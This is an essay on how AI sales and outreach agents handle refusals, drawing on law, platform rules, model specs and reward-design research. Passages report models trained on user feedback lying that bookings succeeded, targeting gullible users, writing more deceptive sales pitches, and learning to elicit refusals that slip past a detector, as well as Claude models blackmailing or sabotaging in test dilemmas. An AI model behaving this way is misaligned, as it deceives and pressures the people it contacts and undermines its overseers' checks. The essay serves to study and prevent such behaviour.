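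Unlike a survey, which mainly benefits other people, a health reminder is supposed to benefit the person who receives it. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022, play a robot that had come to take an elderly patient to physiotherapy. They told it to persuade the patient and wrote the patient's four lines in advance, so only the robot's replies could vary. They produced 14 dialogues, giving the model different information in each, such as the patient's age or an instruction to be assertive.

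| What the patient said | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Not in the mood for physiotherapy | Offered no alternative in any dialogue, and asked why in 2 |
| "No, I am still not up for physiotherapy" | Asked why in 8, strongly recommended going in 4 and offered alternatives in 4 (2 dialogues fall into two groups) |
| Pain in the knee | Suggested an adjusted session in 11, and only other solutions in 3 |
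| Possible flu | Stopped persuading in all 14 |

The robot stopped reliably only when the patient gave a medical reason. In most of the dialogues, two plain refusals didn't stop it, which would teach a real patient to invent a medical reason. But Vonschallen and colleagues are also concerned about the four dialogues in which the robot offered alternatives after the second refusal. The physiotherapists and carers they cite say a robot should try three times before giving up, unless persuading the patient could cause physical harm.

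This has some merit, since missing sessions can slow a patient's recovery. But no real patient took part in the study, so it can't show whether a third attempt helps or just annoys people. Refusing a robot in a care home is also harder than hanging up a phone, because the patient can't easily walk away when it comes into their room.

Many counsellors handle reluctance differently, using *motivational interviewing*. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this method, at first for people with drinking problems. The counsellor reflects back what the person has said instead of arguing, asks about their own reasons for changing, and asks permission before giving advice. If the person pushes back, the counsellor takes this as a sign to change approach. If a patient says, "I am still not up for physiotherapy", the counsellor might answer, "You've had enough of it for today,"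 and then let the patient say more or end the conversation.

The robot sounded similar when it asked why the patient was reluctant. But it was instructed to persuade, so it could use each answer to push for a yes. A sales agent could easily learn this style if it led more people to agree. Fliggy's agent already answers hotel managers' refusals with sympathy and another request. Miller and Rollnick have warned that their method isn't a way of tricking people into doing what they don't want to do.

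### When a no rests on a mistake

One of the best arguments for asking again is that the person may not have understood the question. Dutwin and colleagues cite a finding that in more than half of initial refusals by phone, the person says hello and hangs up. Such a person may not know whether the caller is a researcher, a salesman or a hospital, and so may not have made a decision about the survey.

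A refusal based on a mistake can justify one new ask that corrects it, but few refusals in the Millennium Cohort Study seem to have rested on easily corrected mistakes. Calderwood and colleagues also tested a leaflet that addressed families' common reasons for refusing, and it had no effect on how many changed their minds. The man who turned down the gym had heard the price and understood it. Someone who hangs up on an AI voice may also have understood enough to know they don't want to talk to a machine. If the law allows it, the company could send them one message explaining who called and why, and leave any reply to them.

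"I'm not sure it's worth it" may be a request for information, so an agent can ask, "Would you like to know what it involves?" If the person says no, the agent should accept that. The chance that they want information justifies a question in the same conversation, where they can decline in one word, but not a call next week, which would interrupt them again. "I'll think about it" gives the agent even less reason to call, because the person has said they will consider it themselves.

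### When circumstances change

The cohort families show how much a refusal can depend on timing. But people usually know before an agent does that their knee has healed or their exams are over. For changes like these in people's own lives, the agent should normally just leave a phone number or link that will still work in six months, rather than ask again. If a person says "try me in March", the agent may do so.

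Asking again is easier to defend when something has changed that the person can't see. A clinic can reasonably offer this winter's flu vaccine to a patient who declined last winter's, unless she asked it not to. She stands to gain, and she can check the clinic's claims with her own doctor. A gym could abuse the same argument by changing its prices every week so that it always has an excuse to ask again. The change should therefore relate to the person's reason for refusing, and even a real discount doesn't justify calling someone who said "stop calling me".

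### Reasons, and benefits to others

A defender of persistence could argue that giving people reasons respects their ability to make up their own minds, and that giving up at the first no can be condescending. This is a good argument for explaining an offer honestly once. But reasons help people decide only if they can judge whether they are true. The robot suggested, without any information to support it, that physiotherapy could help the patient's knee. The patient could at least ask a physiotherapist, but a customer who hears that only three places are left usually has no way to check.

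Respecting a person also requires the agent to take their reasons seriously. An agent rewarded only for attendance or sales has no incentive to conclude that the person was right to refuse. After one honest explanation, the agent can leave the information where the person can find it, which respects their judgement at least as well as another call.

The benefit to others is a stronger reason to ask again when nobody can replace the person who refused. A survey needs the people in its sample, and a blood service may need one donor with a rare blood type. A charity can take the same $20 from anyone, so its good cause doesn't justify going back to a person who refused. The same is true of most outreach agents, which can usually find another customer. Even for surveys, the benefit of a second visit seems small, and the person who refused bears the burden. This small benefit justifies one polite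 return after a soft refusal, but it is a poor reason for a third visit.

All of these arguments are about one organisation at a time. In *Response Rates in the European Social Survey*, Beullens, Loosveldt and colleagues (2018) estimate that the average response rate fell from about 62% in the first round to 57% in the seventh. They suggest that the growing number of survey requests may be one reason for people's reluctance to take part. If so, each survey that pursues refusers makes it slightly harder for the next one to get responses.

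Suppose 50 organisations contact a woman in one year, each asks only once more after she refuses, and she refuses again. Each organisation has been fairly restrained, but she has had to say no 100 times. Cheap AI calls make such a year more likely. She may well stop answering calls from strangers, and then survey interviewers and the clinic can't reach her.

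## Written rules on how often an agent may ask

Survey organisations largely let interviewers judge how firmly someone has refused. An AI agent that makes thousands of calls a day needs a rule precise enough for a program to apply. Phone makers, EU lawmakers and the US Supreme Court have written quite different rules about asking again after someone says no.

### Two denials on Android, one on an iPhone

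When an app wants to use a phone's camera or location, it has to ask through a box that the operating system displays. Since Android 11 (2020), a person who taps "Deny" more than once for the same permission doesn't see that box again while the app stays installed. According to Google's Android Developers guide, the second tap implies "don't ask again". On earlier versions, people had to choose a separate option to stop further requests.

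Apple is stricter about apps that want to track people. Apple's *requestTrackingAuthorization(completionHandler:)* describes a one-time request, which the phone doesn't repeat unless the person deletes and reinstalls the app. If someone closes the app while the request is on the screen, Apple records a refusal, according to *App Tracking Transparency*, a guide from OneTrust, which sells consent software. By contrast, a customer who left Amazon's cancellation pages partway through remained a member.

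If each request had the gym's 3% chance of a yes, an app would have a 3% chance of success under Apple's limit and about 6% under Android's, compared with 46% if it asked twenty times.

These limits are hard to get around because the company seeking permission doesn't control the dialog box that asks for it. The Chinese firms that bought robot callers could choose whether to redial people who refused, but an app developer can't make Apple's request appear a second time. The developer can still display its own screens, and OneTrust's software supports one before Apple's request and one after it. In principle, a developer could ask on its own screen first, save Apple's request for people who seem willing, and show everyone else its own screen again every week.

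Google's Android Developers page *Request runtime permissions* also tells developers to keep an app usable after a user refuses a permission, if necessary without the feature that needed it. The gym's equivalent would be to let a member who refuses sales calls keep using the gym as before.

### The EU's rule on choices already made

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates people or seriously impairs their ability to decide freely. Its text, reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation*, mentions repeated requests for a choice that someone has already made, but only as a practice on which the European Commission may issue guidelines. *Recital 67*, part of the law's introduction, includes such requests among the practices that the ban should cover. Courts use recitals to interpret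 a law, but a recital doesn't create a ban by itself, and this one doesn't specify how many requests are too many.

Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or the GDPR already covers. The directive covers most of what businesses do to sell things to consumers, and the GDPR covers requests for consent to use personal data. Repeated sales offers and repeated privacy pop-ups, two of the most familiar kinds of nagging, may therefore fall outside Article 25. The article should still protect some business users, such as a hotel owner who lists rooms on a booking site. She isn't a consumer, so the directive wouldn't cover a pop-up that keeps asking her to lower her prices.

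*The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture* (Jakubek, 2026) examines how these overlapping laws leave companies and consumers unsure which rules apply. The ban hasn't ended the practices either. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom investigated six large platforms, including TikTok and Booking.com, and found that they still steered people towards choices that benefited the platform, in possible breach of Article 25 (EDRi, *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users*, 2025).

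For outreach agents, the main limit of Article 25 is that it covers only the online interfaces of online platforms, so it doesn't apply to the gym's phone calls. It could apply to a chatbot inside a social network's app that keeps asking someone to upload their contacts, unless one of the other laws applies first.

### Fourteen days before police may ask again

American police must tell a suspect in custody that he has a right to a lawyer before they question him, and he can give up that right. If he asks for a lawyer, police must stop questioning him until he has one or until he restarts the conversation himself. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* traces this rule to *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981). If police question him anyway and he agrees to talk, courts presume he didn't agree freely.

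The U.S. Supreme Court's *Maryland v. Shatzer* put a time limit on that presumption in 2010. Michael Shatzer, in prison for another crime, asked for a lawyer when police questioned him about a sexual assault. Police tried again two and a half years later, and he talked without one. The Court allowed prosecutors to use what he said, because the presumption ends once a suspect has had a fourteen-day break from custody. It counted his return to ordinary prison life as a break.

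The *Edwards* rule is meant to stop police from badgering a suspect into giving up a right he has claimed. In a passage that Indiana Courts (2010) reproduce, the Court reasoned that a suspect who has had a break is no longer isolated and has probably been able to consult a lawyer, family or friends. He also knows that he can stop the questioning by asking for a lawyer. The Court thought it "far fetched" that asking him again would wear him down any more than the first request did.

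Justice Scalia wrote the opinion and six other justices joined it in full, according to Gillis's *Break in custody permits re-interrogation*. Justice Stevens accepted the result but objected to the fourteen-day rule. He thought that a suspect who asks for a lawyer, gets none and then faces more questions two weeks later may conclude that he has no real right to one. Simple Justice's *Miranda Offer Valid for 14 Days* (2010) asked how the justices had arrived at two weeks, but accepted that a fixed rule helps police in the field.

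An outreach company could borrow this reasoning to justify calling the man at dinner again after two weeks, but the reasoning addresses only part of what he wants. The *Edwards* rule protects a suspect from talking against his will. The next call would hardly coerce the man, since he is in his own home, can talk to whomever he likes and can hang up, and the break lets the pressure of the first call wear off. But he also wants his phone to stop ringing, and the next call would interrupt him again.

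The break also doesn't limit the number of rounds. A gym that called every fourteen days could make 27 calls in a year. If each call had a 3% chance of getting a yes, the gym would have a 56% chance of getting at least one that year.

### What AI developers publish

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave. A gym's sales agent may run on one of these models, so the rules could affect the man even if the gym has none of its own.

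On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version of the company's rules, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes considering the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect and following social and professional norms. That could help the man, depending on which norm the caller follows. Under ordinary politeness, the caller would hang up when he says no, but the professional norm in telesales is to answer his objection.

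OpenAI's descriptions of its five values include no limit on how many times an agent may ask and no waiting period between requests. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

The ranking of instructions matters more for refusals. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text the model gets from tools, such as a fetched web page or email, has no authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the 2026 version left this order fundamentally unchanged.

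Suppose the gym has told its agent to ask each person three times. If the software passes the man's speech to the model as a user's message, his "no" ranks below the gym's instruction. If he refuses by email and the agent fetches the email with a tool, his "no" has no authority. This is sensible, because otherwise anyone could take over an agent by writing to it.

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models have much the same result. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude should act on from everyone else, whose instructions it should treat as information. Claude should still be considerate to everyone else. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest with the other side but not represent that side's interests. The constitution also rules out influencing people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing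 their reason. But it has no rule about contacting someone again after a refusal, and an honest, friendly fifth call would not clearly break any of these rules.

OpenAI's 2025 rules also commit the company not to let anyone use its models for manipulation "or for undermining human autonomy" on a large scale, and Mowshowitz reports that this commitment is unchanged. A developer could argue that three truthful requests manipulate nobody. The man's firmest protection comes indirectly, from the ban on breaking the law, which the 2025 rules don't let a developer override. If a do-not-call law forbids calling him, an agent should refuse to do it. Both companies' usage policies also forbid their customers from harassing people, but a gym could reasonably doubt that a second call counts as harassment.

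One sentence in the 2026 rules comes close to describing the problem. It prohibits the model from treating its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An agent that calls a man back because it expects him to change his mind makes a similar mistake, but the sentence applies to users, and the man may not be a user.

Developers could fix this by giving everyone authority only over whether an agent may contact them again for the same sender. The man still couldn't change the agent's prices or read its instructions, but the gym couldn't overrule him if he refused further contact.

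### What a rule has to settle

The existing rules differ most in what ends the asking and what allows it to start again.

| Rule | What counts as a no | What it stops | What allows another request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android permissions | Tapping "Deny" twice | One app asking for one permission | Reinstalling the app |
| Apple tracking requests | Declining once, or closing the app | One app asking to track | Reinstalling the app |
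| *Edwards* and *Shatzer* | Clearly asking for a lawyer | Questioning in custody | A lawyer, the suspect starting to talk, or a fourteen-day break |
| Digital Services Act | A choice already made | Some requests by online platforms | The law doesn't specify |

A rule for agents first has to define what counts as a refusal. The *Edwards* rule protects only people who clearly ask for a lawyer. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was too ambiguous to stop the questioning, and that police didn't have to ask what the suspect meant. Apple doesn't need a test for ambiguous answers because its request allows only two. An agent on the phone will hear "I'm all right, thanks" far more often than "I refuse", so its rule should treat a soft refusal as ending at least the current conversation.

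After a refusal, it can help for the agent to ask one question about how much the customer is refusing, such as "Would you like us to stop calling altogether?" A question like "Is it mainly the price?" restarts the pitch. The company should fix the wording in advance, because an agent that chooses its own words may learn to turn the question into an offer. If the customer hangs up without answering, the agent should assume they want no more calls. The FTC's dropped proposal on cancellations would similarly have let a company make offers only to customers who agreed to hear them.

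Unless he says otherwise, the rule should cover everything the gym sells and every way of contacting him. He has no reason to know that the gym treats personal training as a separate campaign or sends its texts from different software. The rule should exempt messages he needs for something he already has, such as a notice that the gym is closing, and list them so that nobody can add a sales pitch.

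The man's refusal should have no end date unless he gives one, for example by saying "not this month". A company could instead copy the five years in one of the American do-not-call rules or the fourteen days in *Shatzer*. An end date makes some sense for police, who may have only one suspect and an unsolved crime, but the gym has other customers to ring, and the man can find its number whenever he likes.

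If a rule lets an agent ask again once the person reopens the subject, it has to list what counts as reopening it. Ringing a gym or asking for a quote clearly does. Reinstalling an app is a weaker sign, since the person may only have bought a new phone, and opening an email or visiting a website is weaker still. An agent optimising for agreement could also treat "How did you get my number?" as renewed interest. The simplest test is whether the person has asked for what they earlier refused, or for information about it.

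Finally, the rule has to specify whether a refusal to one agent binds the sender's other agents. The Supreme Court considered this question for police in *Arizona v. Roberson* (1988). A suspect had asked for a lawyer, and three days later a different officer, who didn't know about the request, questioned him about another crime. The Court held that the *Edwards* rule still applied. The officer could have learned of the request from the file, and the suspect had dealt with the police as a whole. Likewise, a man who refuses one of the gym's agents has refused the gym, so his refusal should bind its other agents.

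### A list that every agent checks

Suppose the gym runs twenty agents that share no records, and each one calls the man once and accepts a no. The gym has the same 46% chance of a yes as if a single agent had asked twenty times. If he never agrees, he has to refuse twenty times, even though each agent has behaved perfectly.

The usual remedy is a *suppression list*, a record of people whom a sender must not contact. When someone refuses, the software adds their phone number, email address and other identifying details, along with the date and scope of the refusal. Before any agent calls or writes, a separate program checks the list and blocks the contact if the recipient is on it. The agent shouldn't be able to skip this step, and contact should stay blocked if the list is unavailable. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before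 its personal agents act. Such a check could consult a suppression list, though the custom rules OpenAI describes belong to the agent's user, not to the people the agent contacts.

When agents check the list matters more with many agents than with one. If each agent copies the list at midnight, a refusal given to one agent at nine in the morning doesn't affect the others until the next day. Agents can avoid this by checking the live list just before each call.

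Matching people is harder. The man may refuse by phone and then get an email at an address the gym has never linked to his number. If the gym fails to match 5% of the 9,700 people who refused its first round of calls, 485 of them will hear from it again. Looser matching, for example by surname and street, catches more of them but also blocks some of their relatives and neighbours. Blocking the wrong person costs the gym $1.20 in expected sales, so it can afford to match loosely. A clinic that did the same might fail to remind a patient about a test she needs. Phone numbers also pass to new owners, so a yes recorded for a number may have come from its previous owner.

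To honour a refusal, the gym has to keep a record of it. If it deletes everything about the man, he will look like a new prospect when it next buys a list of leads. It should keep just enough data to recognise him and use it for nothing else. A list of people who refused is also worth stealing, because it identifies people who answer their phones, and such a list from a debt adviser or a fertility clinic would reveal much more about them.

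Companies sometimes try to protect such lists by *hashing*, which replaces each phone number with a code that nobody can directly reverse. But there are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that hashes a billion a second can try them all in ten seconds and see which codes match. Adding a key to the hashing prevents this as long as the key stays secret. A contractor could also send the gym each number it plans to call and get back only a yes or no, though the contractor could still rebuild parts of the list by asking about enough numbers.

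A do-not-contact list works only for the senders that use it. If each company keeps its own, someone who refuses one gym can still be contacted by another, or by a new company. Phone makers solved a similar problem by putting the limit on apps' requests in the operating system, which every app has to go through. Companies that supply AI agents or phone lines could likewise keep a list that applies to all their customers. A village hall's volunteer could then refuse calls from everyone's personal agents at once. But a firm that owes its customers refunds could add its complaints line to the same list, so a shared list should block only unsolicited requests and still let people's agents pursue what a company owes them.

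### Three rules for the same phone call

The man has just turned down the $40 membership, citing the price and his dinner. Suppose that all the gym's agents share one list and that "stop calling me" ends contact at once, whichever rule the gym uses.

If one refusal ends the matter, the agent apologises, mentions that other plans are on the website and adds him to the list. He may not hear about a $25 off-peak plan he would have liked, but he can look it up after dinner.

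If the gym allows one retention attempt, as ByteDance's test prompt did, the agent offers him the $25 plan. He then has to refuse again or repeat that he is eating. The offer helps him if price was his real reason, but if price was only a polite excuse, his first refusal has accomplished nothing.

If the gym uses a waiting period, the agent apologises and rings back later. The agent sounds as considerate on the first call as it would under the strictest rule, so the man won't know which rule the gym uses until the agent rings again.

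The table shows each rule applied to 10,000 people for a year. In both columns for new members, the first request succeeds 3% of the time.

| Rule | Requests to someone who never agrees | New members if everyone has a 3% chance each time | New members if one person in ten has a 30% chance each time and the rest have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One no ends it | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| One retention attempt | 2 | 591 | 510 |
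| Wait 90 days | 5 | 1,413 | 832 |
| Wait 14 days | 27 | 5,606 | 1,000 |

The retention attempt brings in 210 to 291 more members than stopping at the first no, but also about 9,400 more refusals, or between 32 and 45 for each extra member. The real figure could be better, since a cheaper plan answers some people's objection, or worse, since some will say yes only to end the conversation.

The fourteen-day wait has very different results in the last two columns. In the last one, it gains 490 more members than the retention attempt but leads to 225,000 more requests to people who were never going to join. A cap on the number of rounds would remove most of those requests. With a cap of one return, the wait amounts to a retention attempt made on another day. That is kinder to someone who is eating, but it interrupts him twice.

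The first rule seems best for sales calls to people's homes, because thousands of people avoid having to refuse a second time, while the gym loses a few hundred members it can look for elsewhere. A one-year waiting period suits the clinic better, because each winter's flu vaccine is a new offer.

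## Training targets that would make a refusal final

A program that checks a suppression list can stop the gym's agent from ringing a man who refused last week. During a call, however, the agent chooses its own words, and a program can't act on his refusal until something recognises it. How the agent behaves during the call depends on its *training target*, the quantity that its training increases.

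Suppose the agent calls 1,000 people and asks each to join the gym. Fifty say yes, 300 refuse, and 650 give a less definite answer, such as "I'll think about it". Each sale adds 1 to the agent's reward, and anyone who hasn't joined has a 5% chance of joining if asked again. An agent rewarded only for sales asks all 950 again, for an expected 47.5 more sales, 15 of them from people who had refused.

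### What models learn from approval and sales

Before AI sales calls were common, researchers had already seen rewards of this kind produce manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users tended to give a bad rating if it mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage the user from travelling by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A sales agent could similarly avoid refusals by steering the conversation so that the person never gets round to refusing.

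In another setting, users tempted by things like drugs or theft talked to a therapy chatbot. Only users whose backgrounds made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who reads a few dozen ordinary conversations could therefore miss the problem. Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are.

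The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations with a second language model helped somewhat more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches for electronics. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, who each chose between two pitches for the same product. One method trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. The other also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. Both models had instructions to stay truthful.

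| Model and training | Customer choices won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different Llama runs. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more of them. Human readers preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to the simulated customers.

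The effect isn't universal either. When El and Zou trained the models to write popular social media posts, disinformation nearly tripled with Qwen, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, but fell with Llama from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%. The customers in the sales task also had to choose one of the two pitches, so that experiment included no refusals.

More recently, the 9-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's car agent made more unsupported claims after reinforcement learning. The increase was larger in a 4-billion-parameter version that Wang and colleagues also trained. Its rate of unsupported claims rose from 10.3% to 28.6%, while the share of customers who agreed at least once in three calls rose from 4.8% to 53.4%. When the smaller model practised against one particular fixed customer instead, its rate of unsupported claims stayed at about 10%. How much a sales agent learns to mislead people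 therefore seems to depend partly on whom it practises against.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose the gym's developer subtracts 0.04 from the reward each time the agent asks again after a refusal. Asking again still earns 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 on average, so the agent asks all 300 people again. With a penalty of 0.08, asking again loses 0.03 on average, so the agent stops. But training also makes the agent more persuasive. Once its success rate with these people reaches 10%, asking again earns 0.02 on average and the agent resumes, although they are refusing as clearly as before.

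Even when the average success rate is 5%, the expected reward from pressing some people may exceed the penalty. Perhaps 60 of the 300 have a 15% chance of giving in and the other 240 have a 2.5% chance. With a penalty of 0.08, the agent presses only the 60. A developer who counted asks after a refusal would see an 80% fall and might be pleased, even though the 60 could well be the people who find it hardest to say no twice.

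A penalty above 1 would solve this for every refusal that the training process recognises, because one sale can't earn that much. But the penalty would have to rise with the value of a sale.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* adjusts the price automatically. The developer chooses something to limit, here the number of asks after a refusal, and sets a maximum *d*. Training then tries to

maximise expected sales, subject to expected asks after a refusal ≤ *d*

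A common method is to train the agent on this reward:

sales − λ × (asks after a refusal − *d*)

Training raises λ when the agent exceeds the limit on asks and lowers it when the agent is below the limit. If the agent's success rate doubles from 5% to 10%, λ roughly doubles, and the number of asks stays near the limit.

| Training target | People asked again at 5% success, out of 300 who refused | People asked again at 10% success |
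|---|---|---|
| Sales only | 300 | 300 |
| Penalty of 0.04 | 300 | 300 |
| Penalty of 0.08 | 0 | 300 |
| Constraint of 3 asks per 300 refusals | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal ends the conversation for good | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that everyone has the same chance of giving in and that the training process detects every refusal. If people differ, the agent does best by using its three asks on the three people most likely to give in, which the constraint allows because it only limits an average. The developer could set *d* to zero, but training can only correct lapses that happen during training, and a real customer may refuse in a way the agent has never encountered.

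### Ending the episode at the no

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over an *episode*, such as one phone call. The developer can end the episode as soon as the person refuses. A program outside the model then closes the conversation and blocks further contact, and the agent gets no reward if the person joins later. The agent can therefore earn nothing more from the 300 people who refused, however persuasive it becomes.

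Without the rule about later credit, the agent could still earn its reward by calling the person again the next day. The rule should also cover people who come back on their own. If a man who refused later rings the gym to join, the gym can sell him a membership. But if training credited the agent with that sale, the agent would gain by ending every refused call with "this price is only available until Friday".

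Ending the episode at a clear refusal, however, gives the agent a reason to prevent one. A clear no is now worth nothing to the agent, while "I'll think about it" is worth 0.05 expected sales, because the agent may ask that person again. If a vaguer question turns 100 of the 300 refusals into hesitant answers, the agent expects five more sales without making anyone keener on the gym. An agent rewarded only for sales would gain nothing from asking the vaguer question, since it would have asked those 100 people again anyway.

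The developer could also end the episode after a hesitant answer. This removes the incentive to avoid refusals but loses the gym another 32.5 expected sales, about twice as many as it loses by leaving the 300 alone. Alternatively, the developer could reward the agent for getting a clear no. With a reward of 0.05, the agent has no reason to prefer hesitation to a refusal, or the reverse. At 0.04 it still avoids refusals, and at 0.06 it might start prompting them with questions like "You don't want to join, do you?" The right figure also changes whenever the agent's success rate does, which is the same problem that penalties had.

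Training would also still count the refusal as a failure, as ByteDance's training did, and would discourage whatever the agent had said before the refusal, even a clear question.

### Reading a no as an objection

If the agent decides what counts as a refusal, training will affect that decision. The agent gets no reward if it classes "No, it's too expensive" as a refusal but 0.05 if it classes it as an objection, so training favours calling it an objection. It is safer to identify refusals with a separate detector that the agent's training can't alter.

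A detector that catches 93% of refusals would miss 21 of the 300, and one that catches 69% would miss 93. Su and colleagues found roughly these accuracies for their trained classifier and GPT-4o, respectively, but they tested the models on sorting customers by buying interest, so either model might catch more or fewer refusals.

If the agent asks the people the detector missed again, the gym expects about one sale with the better detector and nearly five with the worse one. Switching to the better detector would therefore lose the gym sales, so it has little commercial reason to pay for one.

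A detector's accuracy can also fall because the agent changes. Suppose that 270 of the 300 refusals are plain and the detector catches 98% of them, while the other 30 are indirect and it catches 48%. Overall it catches 279, or 93%. If training then teaches the agent to ask in a way that makes people refuse indirectly, and the split becomes 150 plain and 150 indirect, the same detector catches only 219, or 73%. This can happen without the agent planning it, because conversations in which the detector misses a refusal go on longer and sometimes end in a sale, so training reinforces whatever led to them.

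The developer can make the detector end calls on weaker evidence of a refusal. If this cuts off 10% of the 650 hesitant people, the gym loses the chance to ask 65 people a second time, and with it about three sales, though any of them can still ring the gym. That loss seems acceptable in return for missing fewer refusals. The developer should also have people label a random sample of the current agent's calls and retrain the detector on them, because last year's calls won't contain the kinds of refusal that this year's agent has learned to elicit.

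### No credit for changing the answer

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the agent's incentive to influence certain parts of the world. They call a part of the world *delicate* if designers find it hard to specify what they want for it and deliberate influence can easily do harm. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. A decision about whether to join a gym seems to fit too, since nobody can specify how many of the 1,000 people ought to say yes.

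The method starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For the gym's agent, the path runs from its wording, through the person's refusal, to the sale. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects that reach the reward without passing through the refusal.

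Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river to get past. A penalty of 11 for pushing would prevent this, because 10 − 11 is less than 1, but the designer has to foresee the pushing and set the penalty high enough. If a better ice cream raised the reward to 15, the agent would push again.

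Under a path-specific objective, the designer calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent did. The agent therefore gains no reward by pushing the person off, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, if a man who refused a gym membership rings the gym in March, the agent may sell him one, though it never had a reason to try to change his mind.

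To apply the method to the first request, the developer needs a default, such as "Would you like to join? It's fine to say no." If 50 of the 1,000 people would say yes to this and cleverer wording gets 90 to agree, the agent still gets credit only for the 50. It can earn more by finding those 50 people the right plan or making fewer mistakes with their bookings, but not by persuading the other 40. After a refusal, the default is that the refusal stands, so a later yes earns nothing.

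This method goes further than ending the episode, because the agent no longer gains by keeping people from giving a clear answer. But it also removes the credit for honest persuasion. Some of the extra 40 may have joined because the agent explained the off-peak plan well, and others because they felt cornered. The method discards both effects because both pass through the person's decision. A developer could try to separate the effect of what the person knows from the effect of guilt or fatigue, but would then have to measure each of them.

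Even the simpler version is difficult to measure. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, experiments generally can't identify these effects without further assumptions. The gym could ask a random group the plain question and count how many agree. A ten-turn call is harder to measure because each turn depends on earlier replies, and the developer would probably need simulated customers. If those customers agree too readily, the developer will overestimate how many people would have joined anyway and credit the agent for sign-ups it got through pressure.

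An agent with no reason to pressure people may still do it by accident. If its reward also favours short calls, and "I've reserved your place from Monday" finishes a call faster than an open question, the agent would use the pushier line. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar side effect in a simulated news feed where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Their method slowed the change in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but it didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. Repeated phone calls could wear people down in the same way, so the gym would still need a limit on how often the agent asks.

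### Teaching the agent why

Every target so far depends on the developer correctly specifying what counts as a refusal and how the agent should respond. Another approach is to train the model to understand why a person's refusal matters, in the hope that it will then handle refusals nobody anticipated.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this approach on worse behaviour than pestering. They put Anthropic's Claude models in invented dilemmas where the AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed more of the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

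A different set of examples, in which Claude advised people on their own dilemmas, worked as well as the largest set of AI dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Claude did not rewrite its answers to fit its constitution, the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic also reported in a 2026 summary of *Model Spec Midtraining* that teaching a model the content of its written rules improves how it generalises from later alignment training.

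A developer could write similar examples about refusals, such as one where a shop owner asks whether to ring a customer who has said no but can clearly afford the product, and the assistant explains why the customer's answer should be final. An agent trained on enough of these might recognise "I'm all right, thanks" as a refusal even when the detector misses it. But while nearly everyone condemns blackmail, sales manuals recommend answering an objection, so the examples would probably have to overcome an assumption, learned from human writing, that a second ask is normal.

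It is also unclear whether the effects of such training would last if the model were later rewarded for sales. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this later training was also aimed at harmlessness. They say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to exploit its reward in environments that encourage this. Rewarding a model for sales could easily create such an environment.

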